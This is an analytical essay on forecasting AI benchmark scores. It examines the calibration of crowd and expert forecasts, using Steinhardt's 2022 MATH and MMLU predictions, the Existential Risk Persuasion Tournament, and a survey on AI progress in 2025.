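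Organisers of benchmark contests seldom have such a record, and in 2021 half of Hypermind's 90% intervals missed the actual result. It is safer for them to average probabilities, publish the whole curve, and accept that it may be somewhat too wide. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, suggests using both averages for the additional insight. A large gap between them would show readers disagreement that either average alone might hide.

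### Carlini's questionnaire

Forecasts can sometimes show that people are overconfident before anyone knows the outcome. For the forecasters at 30 and 70, the variance of their means is 400, so by the equation above their squared errors must average at least 400, whatever the score turns out to be. Their typical error is therefore at least 20 points, although each claimed a standard deviation of 5.

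Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, found this pattern among readers of his website. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he posted about 30 questions on what AI would be able to do by 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions that asked for a probability. For the other half, respondents gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions were holding up.

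Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed the answers in February 2025, when it was too early to grade them. His example was a question about the share of contestants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. If half the respondents had answered 50% to 75% and the other half 80% to 99%, for instance, at least half would have to be wrong. Anyone could have entered 0% to 100%, which was certain to contain the result. Carlini also noted that OpenAI's o3 had probably passed 90% already, which would rule out every range that ended below that.

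He found the same overconfidence throughout the questionnaire, as much among people who expected AI to take everyone's job as among people who thought AI was a fad. His respondents had chosen to take part, and some may not have understood what a 90% range requires, so the result is weak evidence about professional forecasters. Averaging the quantiles of such a group would be misleading, because it would produce a narrow range around the middle, where there might be few respondents.

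The same test applies to the expert panel. If every expert were well calibrated, the variance within their individual forecasts would be at least as large as the variance between their means, averaged over many questions. A split of 49% to 51% is at that limit, which would require the group's average to have no error, so the experts' ranges were probably somewhat too narrow. This is weak evidence, because it depends on the extrapolated tails and on a small set of questions that all concern AI.

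### Five causes and the reasons that would tell them apart

A reader who sees only "50% (45% to 55%)" can't tell why the range is narrow. The organiser's method may have narrowed it. The forecasters may have relied on the same evidence, or anchored on a number they saw on the screen, or copied it. They may be overconfident, or have good reason to be confident. The rationales would differ depending on the cause.

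If the method of aggregation or display made the range narrow, the rationales will not match the chart. With the two camps, half the comments would argue for about 30 and half for about 70, and nobody would defend 50. With the medians at 48, 50 and 52, people would write that almost anything between 30 and 70 could happen, while the chart showed a spread of 4 points. Comments would also reveal a limit like Hypermind's cap, though an organiser can reveal most of these problems by publishing the individual ranges and the aggregation rule. The remaining causes are much harder to tell apart without rationales.

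Shared evidence makes forecasters agree without making them accurate. Suppose twenty people all rely on one trend line, which is off by 10 points in a typical year, and each adds a personal error of about 3 points. Their medians will have a standard deviation of about 3, but their average will still be off by about 10, and adding another hundred people who use the same line wouldn't help. Members of the expert panel all saw the same background information and baseline for each question. For AI-assisted work hours, the baseline was 2%, from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%. Experts who multiplied that baseline by an expected growth rate would all have carried the same error into their forecasts.

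Rationales that name their sources can show whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. If twenty comments cite the same trend, an organiser should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. If one forecaster extends the trend, another reasons from the history of similar tests, and a third looks at developers' spending, and all three arrive at about 50%, their agreement is much stronger evidence. Asking forecasters what they know that the others probably don't would help.

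Copying often makes sense for an individual forecaster. ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems alongside human forecasters, supplies the current market price for its market questions. *The copier line*, a forum post, reports that submitting this price unchanged would have beaten 442 of 527 forecasters (84%). But if a group of forecasters all copy the same number, their medians will be close together and add no information beyond that number.

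A copier's rationale cites the crowd, or gives reasons that don't lead to any particular number. To detect anchoring, an organiser can check whether the argument would still lead to the same forecast without the displayed figure. This check can fail because people may anchor without noticing and then write a fluent justification. As a precaution against anchoring, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* set its probabilities before opening prediction markets on the same questions, and planned to adjust them after early trading. An organiser could similarly collect a number and a reason from each person before showing the crowd's forecast, or could show different starting figures to different groups and compare their answers.

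Overconfident forecasters usually explain the centre of their range and neglect its edges. Ruth's steady rise of 20 points a year supports a forecast of 50%, but to justify a range of 45% to 55% she would have to describe how much the yearly gains had varied. A useful question for her is, "Suppose the score ends up above your range. What happened?" If she at once suggests that a developer trained a model specially for the test, and cannot say why that is unlikely, her range is too narrow. An organiser can also check whether her comment mentions the events that other forecasters expect. Once the results are in, the organiser can count how many fell inside the ranges. Anyone can now do this for the survey that Binksmith and colleagues ran, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses its outcome.

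A forecaster with good grounds for a narrow range can give reasons that other people can check. For a question that closes in two weeks, these might be that the top score has changed only twice in the past year, that no developer has announced a new model, and that the test is too expensive for most people to run. Some experts on the panel defended wide ranges in the same way, and one wrote that predicting breakthroughs "is notoriously difficult". Even a forecaster with strong reasons for a narrow range should allow for a surprise release like Minerva's.

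## Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts: checking the reasons against events

After the Hypermind crowd's MATH forecast missed by a wide margin, Steinhardt decided to make his own. In July 2022 he published *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, which gave his probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023 and explained his reasoning. A year later he graded the forecasts and then, separately, the reasoning.

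Steinhardt and his research group made the forecasts in one hour. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down initial forecasts, discussed them and revised. He credited five colleagues with most of the considerations and encouraged other research groups to try the exercise.

### Building the MATH forecast

The best MATH score at the time was Minerva's 50.3%. Steinhardt asked how Minerva had done so well and whether anyone could push the same methods further. Minerva did well partly because of voting, in which it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct answers match. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that voting raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%.

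Steinhardt thought the easiest gain would come from choosing better among the model's solutions. When a smaller version of Minerva tried each problem 256 times, it produced at least one correct and properly reasoned solution to 68% of the problems, but voting found the right answer to only 43%. Perfect selection would therefore add about 25 points, and he could easily imagine a gain of 8. He added about 5 points for more training on mathematical text, because Google had trained the largest Minerva on only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens (fragments of words) it had collected.

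Steinhardt based another 4 points on a short calculation. Google had trained PaLM, the general model Minerva was built on, on too little text for its size. DeepMind's results with Chinchilla suggested that fixing this would help about as much as making the model four times bigger. The largest Minerva was 8.7 times the size of the next one and scored 7 points higher. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is about 64% of an 8.7-fold increase, which gives 4.5 points, close to his 4. He allowed 3 to 5 points for better step-by-step reasoning, a couple for a larger model and perhaps a little for cleaner text.

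If all of this happened, the gain would be 22 to 24 points. Steinhardt forecast a median gain of 21 points (25th percentile 14, 80th percentile 28) if some large organisation tried to improve the score.

He estimated the chance that nobody would from the rate of past publications. Since the start of 2019, six language models had set broad records, or about 1.7 a year, and he guessed that 1.1 papers a year made a serious attempt at mathematics. If such papers arrive at random at a steady rate, the chances of a year with none are

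$$e^{-1.7} \approx 0.18 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33.$$

If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of neither appearing would be 6%. Steinhardt raised it to 12% because a slow year for language models is probably a slow year for mathematics too, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

He also extended the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he put at 2.9 points a month. Another year at that pace would bring it to 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he guessed that the next year would go 60% as fast, and got 71%. (His dates actually imply about 2.7 points a month, which would give 70%. Readers can catch a slip like this only if the forecaster shows the arithmetic.)

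The list of possible gains and the trend both pointed to 71%, and he made that his median. Then he looked at Metaculus, where the crowd's median was 74%, and raised his to 73%. His final distribution gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%.

### Building the MMLU forecast

Researchers had already made many attempts at MMLU, and progress had been steadier, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and he expected them to rise at 75% of that pace, or 10.8 points over the year.

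But he didn't start from 67.5%. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57 in the test. It scored 75.0% on them against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would score

$$67.5 + (75.0 - 54.9) \times \tfrac{19}{57} = 74.2.$$

Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of PaLM and Chinchilla. This was uncertain because Google owned PaLM and DeepMind owned Chinchilla, so at least one of them would have to train a new model. Starting from 74.2%, five more points from other easy improvements would bring the score to 79.2%, while the trend would bring it to 85%. He settled on a median of 82%, after allowing an 18% chance that no record-setting language model would appear.

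Starting the trend from 74.2% was debatable, because nobody had built a system with that score. The same trend would have reached only 78.3% if it had started from the actual record.

### The results and the other crowds

The best eligible MATH score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. The other forecasts for the same date, as they stood when he published, were as follows.

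| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 83% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment; Steinhardt said only that it was close to his own. If it is right, he and the Metaculus crowd missed by the same total, 7.8 points, though he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better. He had also adjusted his forecasts after looking at Metaculus, which made his MATH forecast slightly worse, since the result, 69.6%, was at about the 47th percentile of the distribution he drew before he looked. The crowd later moved further from the result. The last forecast recorded in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, both above the result.

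Hypermind did worst. Steinhardt thought its MATH forecast was reasonable, perhaps better than his, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. The MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. Steinhardt had criticised that forecast in advance, writing that its median of 72.5% "intuitively seems too low to me", given that combining two existing models already implied 74.2%.

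This objection was stronger than he made it sound. Anyone who gave the combination a 65% chance of happening had to put their median at 74.2% or higher, because more than half of their probability lay at or above that score. Even a Hypermind forecaster who thought neither company would bother had reason to doubt 72.5%, because it implied a rise of only 5 points in a year, which at the recent pace would have taken about four months. Hypermind kept the question open until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his argument, and its crowd still ended up far too low. A reader of his post later pointed out that another Google model, Flan-PaLM, had reached 75.2%.

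Nobody can say whether the Hypermind forecasters had seen the 74.2% argument or what they thought of it. A reader asked whether some of their forecasts were left over from 2021, which the published curve doesn't show either. A sentence or two of explanation from each forecaster would have answered these questions. One participant had a good reason to forecast a high score, having learned GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public, and withdrew from the question because of it. One reader thought this was unnecessary because a forecasting market should welcome inside information, while another thought that a person bound by a confidentiality agreement has no right to trade on it.

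Steinhardt also ranked the experts and superforecasters from a 2022 forecasting tournament, but only provisionally, because its questions were about 2024. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later analysis of the tournament, participants underestimated progress on both benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Steinhardt's comparison changed his opinion of researchers as forecasters. In 2022 he had thought, based on hallway conversations, that they underestimated progress even more than the crowd did. Researchers who made formal predictions for a small reward did much better, though he acknowledged that those who volunteer predictions may be more likely to be right.

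### Right for the right reasons

Steinhardt's second test was whether the score had risen for the reasons he gave. He wrote that if he had expected better prompting to drive progress on MATH and most of the gain had come from larger models, his picture of the situation would have been wrong even if his forecast of the score was accurate. This matters for the next forecast, because someone who wrongly credits prompting for the gain will expect little from a larger model next year, and this year's accurate forecast gives them no reason to reconsider.

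To apply it, he needed to know where the 69.6% came from. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from OpenAI's GPT-4 and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then had the model write solutions to practice problems, and trained it once on the solutions with correct final answers so that it would write one step per line. Steinhardt estimated how much each change had contributed. The table sets his estimates beside the gains he had listed in 2022.

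| Source of improvement on MATH | Points he thought possible in 2022 | Points he credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, at most 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 4 | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not listed | 2 |

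The right-hand column adds up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great". He named most of the sources that mattered, and several were about as large as he expected. He forgot that developers usually also train a larger model on more text, which helps separately from size. He also forgot that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4 was a stronger model than PaLM, but Lightman and colleagues gave it far less specialised mathematical training than Minerva had received. And when he wrote about better step-by-step reasoning, he probably meant better prompts, but the 8 points came from training the model on its own correct solutions.

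A stricter grader could add up the errors in individual rows, which come to about 23 points, more than the whole gain, if the range of 3 to 5 is counted as 4. The totals differ by only 5 points because the shortfalls in the first two rows offset the surpluses lower down. A forecast can therefore be close to the result and still fail the test, because the forecaster overestimated one cause and underestimated another. This comparison is a little unfair to Steinhardt, who never expected every item on his list to happen, so forecasting 8 points for an item that contributed none is less than an 8-point mistake.

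The zero is partly due to the forecasting question's rules, which excluded anything trained on the test set. Lightman and colleagues did improve on majority voting. They paid people to label the steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear, used the 800,000 labels to train a second model to check solutions, and let it pick the best one. This raised the score to 78.2%. But they had trained the checker on 4,500 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems and scored the system on the other 500, so the result didn't count. If it had, the official result would have been at about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st, and his first item would have been a success.

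He had also contradicted himself on this point without noticing. He thought a better selection method was the easiest gain available, but a few paragraphs later he doubted that anyone could easily build an effective automatic checker for problems as varied as those in MATH, or would seriously try within the year. A checker is a selection method, and Lightman and colleagues built one within a year. His 2023 review covered the first claim but not the second, though he said its list of claims wasn't comprehensive.

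His division of the credit is also uncertain. OpenAI had published little about GPT-4's size or training data, so the 4 points for better balance, the 5 for a larger model and the 2 for more general text are guesses. He based the 8 points for training on correct solutions on what remained after the other guesses, and on an earlier experiment in which a similar technique raised a model's score on simpler word problems from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues wrote that this training was meant only to teach the format. They could have measured its effect by testing the model with and without it.

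On MMLU, Steinhardt rated his reasoning "fairly good". He had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. He had probably underestimated how much scale would help, since the specific improvements he listed only reached 79.2%, 7 points below GPT-4's score. He had also expected better step-by-step prompting to contribute. GPT-4's developers didn't use it for the result that counted, but he scored this as a near miss because the methods were public and researchers had used them on other tests. He had given only a 20% chance that the record would go to a system that looks up information while answering, and GPT-4 did not look anything up.

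Steinhardt advised himself to leave room for "other". Companies may use training tricks that they don't report, and a well-known improvement may go unused because nobody has got around to it. He gave no rule for how much room to leave. The MATH table suggests that an allowance for "other" should cover losses as well as gains, and should affect the width of the forecast at least as much as its centre.

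### How far two questions go

Two results near the middle of a forecaster's distributions are modest evidence of good calibration. If a forecaster's ranges were half as wide as they should be, a result would fall between the quartiles about 26% of the time instead of 50%, and two independent results would both do so about 7% of the time instead of 25%. Steinhardt's two results are therefore three or four times as likely from a well-calibrated forecaster as from this overconfident one.

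The two results weren't independent, because GPT-4 produced both. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 in July 2023 instead of that spring, Steinhardt's forecasts might well have been too high on both questions. The MATH result is also imprecise because Lightman and colleagues measured it on only 500 problems. The choice of problems gives it a standard error of about 2 points, enough to move it several percentiles in Steinhardt's distribution.

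Steinhardt made the forecasts, chose which of his claims to check and judged the results. Under the rules, he would also have decided any ambiguous case about the MATH score, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy" in the original post. He reported the misses, and because he had published his reasoning a year earlier, he couldn't revise it to fit the outcome. Other people can use the same post to grade him differently, as with the checker. They can't grade the Metaculus crowd's reasoning this way, because its median combined many people's views and had no single argument behind it.

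For later years, Steinhardt's post adopted the Metaculus medians as an approximation to what he would have believed if he had thought about it more. These put the MATH record at 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. Metaculus recorded 94.8% on its similar question for January 2025, nearly 7 points above the median for June 2025. Steinhardt gave no itemised reasoning for those years, so the post doesn't show which source of progress he and the crowd had underestimated.

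## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: rewarding forecasters for their arguments

Steinhardt could grade his reasoning because he had written it down, but his post covered one hour of thinking by one research group. The same summer, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasting, paid a much larger group to forecast benchmark scores, explain their forecasts and try to persuade each other.

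The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It mainly covered threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, with some questions about events as late as 2100. The organisers also asked short-run questions, several of them about AI benchmarks, to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on these threats. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse these figures.

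### Paying for arguments

A forecasting tournament normally rewards forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works badly for existential risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including Karger, therefore used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, rewarding participants for closely predicting other participants' forecasts. Someone who put a risk at 10% but expected the others to put it at 2% could report both numbers, and the organisers could check the 2% without waiting until 2100.

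The tournament's organisers also awarded prizes for good rationales, whereas Hypermind's fixed prize pool had discouraged forecasters from sharing good arguments. They tried out a bonus for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted the others' forecasts. Persuasive writing alone doesn't earn this bonus, but someone who persuades a whole group of something false will also find it easy to predict what the group thinks. Only the real outcome can reveal that mistake, and the benchmark questions were among the few whose outcomes would be known within about two years.

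The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and finally considered other teams' forecasts. They could revise their numbers and their reasons throughout. Each team wrote a summary of the main arguments its members had made for their different forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, merged these summaries into one list of arguments about AI and quoted the original passages by question and team number.

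A reader can trace an argument on the list to a particular team's answer, such as team 343's answer to question 44, but not to individual forecasters, because the teams wrote about "a few forecasters" and "other team members" without giving each person's number. This makes it hard to tell how much any argument changed anyone's forecast.

Sorting the arguments also caused trouble. Hadshar notes two passages in which team 341 listed evidence of fast AI progress as a reason for lower forecasts. The team may have confused two kinds of question. A lower number means faster progress when forecasters predict the year in which something will happen, but slower progress when they predict the probability that it will happen by a given year. Labels such as "faster" and "slower" would have avoided the problem.

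### The benchmark forecasts in July and October

The participants forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. They also forecast scores on QuALITY, a test of how well a system understands long texts, and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022 and the typical final one from October.

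In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Google had announced Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June. A forecaster who knew this and chose 55% would have been almost certain that the record would rise by less than 5 points in two years, after it rose by 43 points in the previous sixteen months. It is much more likely that most superforecasters thought the record was still about 7%.

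A 95th percentile of 55% doesn't look too low for forecasters starting from 7%. The Hypermind crowd's central forecast for June 2024 had been 31%. The superforecasters may have reasoned sensibly from a number that was a few weeks out of date. Steinhardt allowed that they may have run out of time, and that the AI experts, whose first-stage forecasts were much higher, may have heard about Minerva before the deadline. He still counted the forecast against the superforecasters' intuitions. People who thought a score of 50% so unlikely by 2024 evidently did not expect a system to reach it in the summer of 2022.

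A written reason would show whether a forecast rests on an outdated fact or a poor judgement. If a forecaster writes, "The record is 7%, so even two very good years would leave it around 50%", a teammate can correct the figure with a link and see whether the forecast changes. If the forecaster writes that competition mathematics is beyond language models, the teammate needs to reply differently.

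The superforecasters' final MATH forecasts were much higher. One participant's later rationale cited the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" This lesson is reasonable but leaves open how much to raise a forecast. The crowd's errors in that contest ranged from 38 points too low to about 4 too high, depending on the benchmark, so a forecaster correcting for past pessimism could have justified almost any increase.

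The AI experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt, who registered his own forecast at about the same time, had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. Two of his comparisons imply that the superforecasters' median was below 80%. Their 95th percentile was also lower than the experts', but it was more than 15 points above their median, a wider gap than the experts had.

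In August 2023, before the results were known, Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the truth because it had an extra year of information. He checked how much probability it placed on scores above each group's 95th percentile. For a group with sensible upper limits, that probability should be roughly 5%.

| Forecasters | MATH in 2024 | MMLU in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 25% | about 50% |
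| AI experts | about 15% | about 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |

The superforecasters' MMLU figure is the worst. They had given a 5% chance to scores that Metaculus forecasters, a year later, considered as likely as not. Steinhardt thought he had done better than the AI experts because he had practised calibration, and he thought most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. His median was almost identical to the experts', and they differed only in how much probability they gave to a very high score.

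### The arguments for faster and slower progress

The arguments Hadshar collected concern broader questions than a single score, but one of those questions is close to a benchmark question. It asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria: pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person; answer questions well in many fields; solve interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark; and learn a difficult Atari game from 100 hours of play or less. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

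Participants who expected fast progress pointed to recent language models and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models and more data will be enough without new theoretical breakthroughs. They also noted that researchers had been reaching milestones sooner than expected. Participants who expected slow progress answered that current methods have limits that more computing power can't remove, and that optimistic predictions about AI had been failing for about 75 years. Team 341 thought its members disagreed mainly over whether to extend the trend of the past year or two or to rely on the longer history.

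That crux is more useful for forecasting general AI than for forecasting benchmark scores. The long history of disappointment is about machines that match people in general, and it gives little reason to expect a particular test score to stop rising within two years. The limits of current methods give little reason either, since a forecaster can believe that scaling will never produce general intelligence and still expect it to raise MMLU by 20 points.

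The recent trend wasn't a reliable guide either. The record score on MATH had been rising by about 2.7 points a month, which would have taken it from 50.3% to 100% by the end of 2023. That projection was well above the actual record in June 2023, which was 69.6%. For the end of 2024, it was about 5 points above 94.8%, the figure Metaculus used to resolve Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021). The AI experts' median forecast of 80% was about 15 points below that figure.

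Many arguments on the list appeal to other forecasters. Teams cited the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus crowd, and team 341 suggested deferring somewhat to people who had studied the subject for a long time. Such deference can be wise, but several of these sources had moved their dates closer for the same reason, a run of impressive models in 2022, so their forecasts were not independent evidence.

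The list also doesn't show which arguments most participants believed. It includes the argument that people may be living in a simulation where nobody can build general AI alongside the argument about the limits of scaling. Team 336 was more candid than most when it warned that the majority of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

### The scores in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome of each of the four AI questions. For a benchmark score, this is presumably the probability of a score at least that high.

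| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score in 2024 | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question the experts gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters gave it, which supports the provisional ranking Steinhardt made in 2023. The four questions aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results together. The combined evidence is therefore much closer in weight to that of one question than to the ratio of about 65 obtained by multiplying the four ratios.

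The experts' probability of 21.4% for the MATH result seems inconsistent with their 95th percentile of 95%. If the record was 94.8%, they should have given a score that high only about a 5% chance. The institute may have settled its question on a lower score than Metaculus did, since organisers differ over which results to count. But the method of combining forecasts could also explain the gap. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 60% to a score at least that high. The median is 5% and the average is 21.6%. A percentile based on medians can therefore seem to contradict a probability based on an average, even though both correctly describe the same people's forecasts.

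The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, partly because they did worse on other topics. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress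 than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

This weakens the case that the AI experts understood AI better. They may have known something about language models that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have had a specialist's optimism about their own field, which in this case turned out to be right. Recruitment could also have produced that optimism. About 42% of the tournament's experts, and 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members expect advanced AI soon. An expert who had written "a larger model with more mathematical text should reach 80%" would have shown some knowledge of the subject, unlike one who had written only that AI is moving fast.

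The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. In contrast, AI benchmark scores move quickly, and a forecast of no change from 50.3% would have missed the MATH record by more than 40 points.

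### What four months of discussion changed

The participants were supposed to learn from one another, and Hadshar reports how much their forecasts converged. On the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' medians rose by 35%. On whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the standard deviation fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts.

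The experts' figures look dramatic but come from nine people on one question and five on the other. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, and then the last one moves to 29%. The standard deviation rises about 205%, from 2.8 to 8.6 percentage points, although the other four haven't changed their forecasts.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had dropped out, so a change in the spread of forecasts can reflect who stayed as well as who was persuaded. The superforecasters could also converge among themselves without agreeing with the experts. The institute concluded that few minds changed, even among the most active participants, despite the payments for persuasion.

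Some superforecasters still had inconsistent views after the discussion. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of them gave general AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference, so at least some of them were responding to the wording.

Several participants blamed the format. One who commented on the announcement said that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that most people's notes seemed hasty. His team was a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that the platform "wasn't really designed to get deep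 into the weeds of particular disagreements".

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. He said the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions (the institute's 172 presumably counts each date separately) and would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes. His one clear success at persuasion was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. Persuading him took a specific objection and answer, which a summary of a team's general arguments rarely provides.

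The evidence that discussion improved accuracy is weak. The superforecasters' MATH forecast improved between July and October, but they also had three more months to hear about Minerva, and no comparison group spent those months without discussion. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a difference more than five times the gap between the groups. Computing the median requires only the forecasts, not the arguments behind them. It still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

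The written arguments explain only part of the underestimate. Many participants distrusted recent progress, and some knew that earlier forecasters had been too low, but the arguments don't show how a participant got from that distrust to a particular MATH score. Steinhardt could check his written estimate that better selection among solutions might add 8 points, but nobody can check whether the 9.3% probability that superforecasters gave to the actual MATH score came from doubts about scaling, memories of past hype, or ranges that were too narrow.

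The benchmark forecasts also mattered less to the larger dispute than one might expect. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, though they were far apart on the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides, and its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find out what they disagreed about.

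## The AI 2025 survey: optional comments read after the results

The tournament's organisers paid people to exchange arguments for four months. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a much cheaper online survey. It asked people to forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, and respondents could add a comment or an 80% interval to their forecasts. A year later, an analyst at Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results and read the comments to find out why people had been right or wrong.

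### The respondents and the results

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith and colleagues promoted it on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew, and had 421 respondents after filtering. Since every question was optional, 345 to 380 people answered each benchmark question.

About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would be extremely bad for humanity. Epoch AI thinks the group probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else, so its record shouldn't be taken to represent AI researchers in general.

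Three of the five benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and FrontierMath) have already come up. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and a strong engineer's solution scores 1, so a system that beats the engineer scores above 1. OSWorld has about 370 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.

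| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right, except on Cybench. But it first recorded the OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6 points to nearly 13. OSWorld scores are also hard to compare because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

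The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among people who answered afterwards. Together, the two groups had a median of 40%. If the organisers had opened the survey a month earlier or later, the combined median would probably have been further off.

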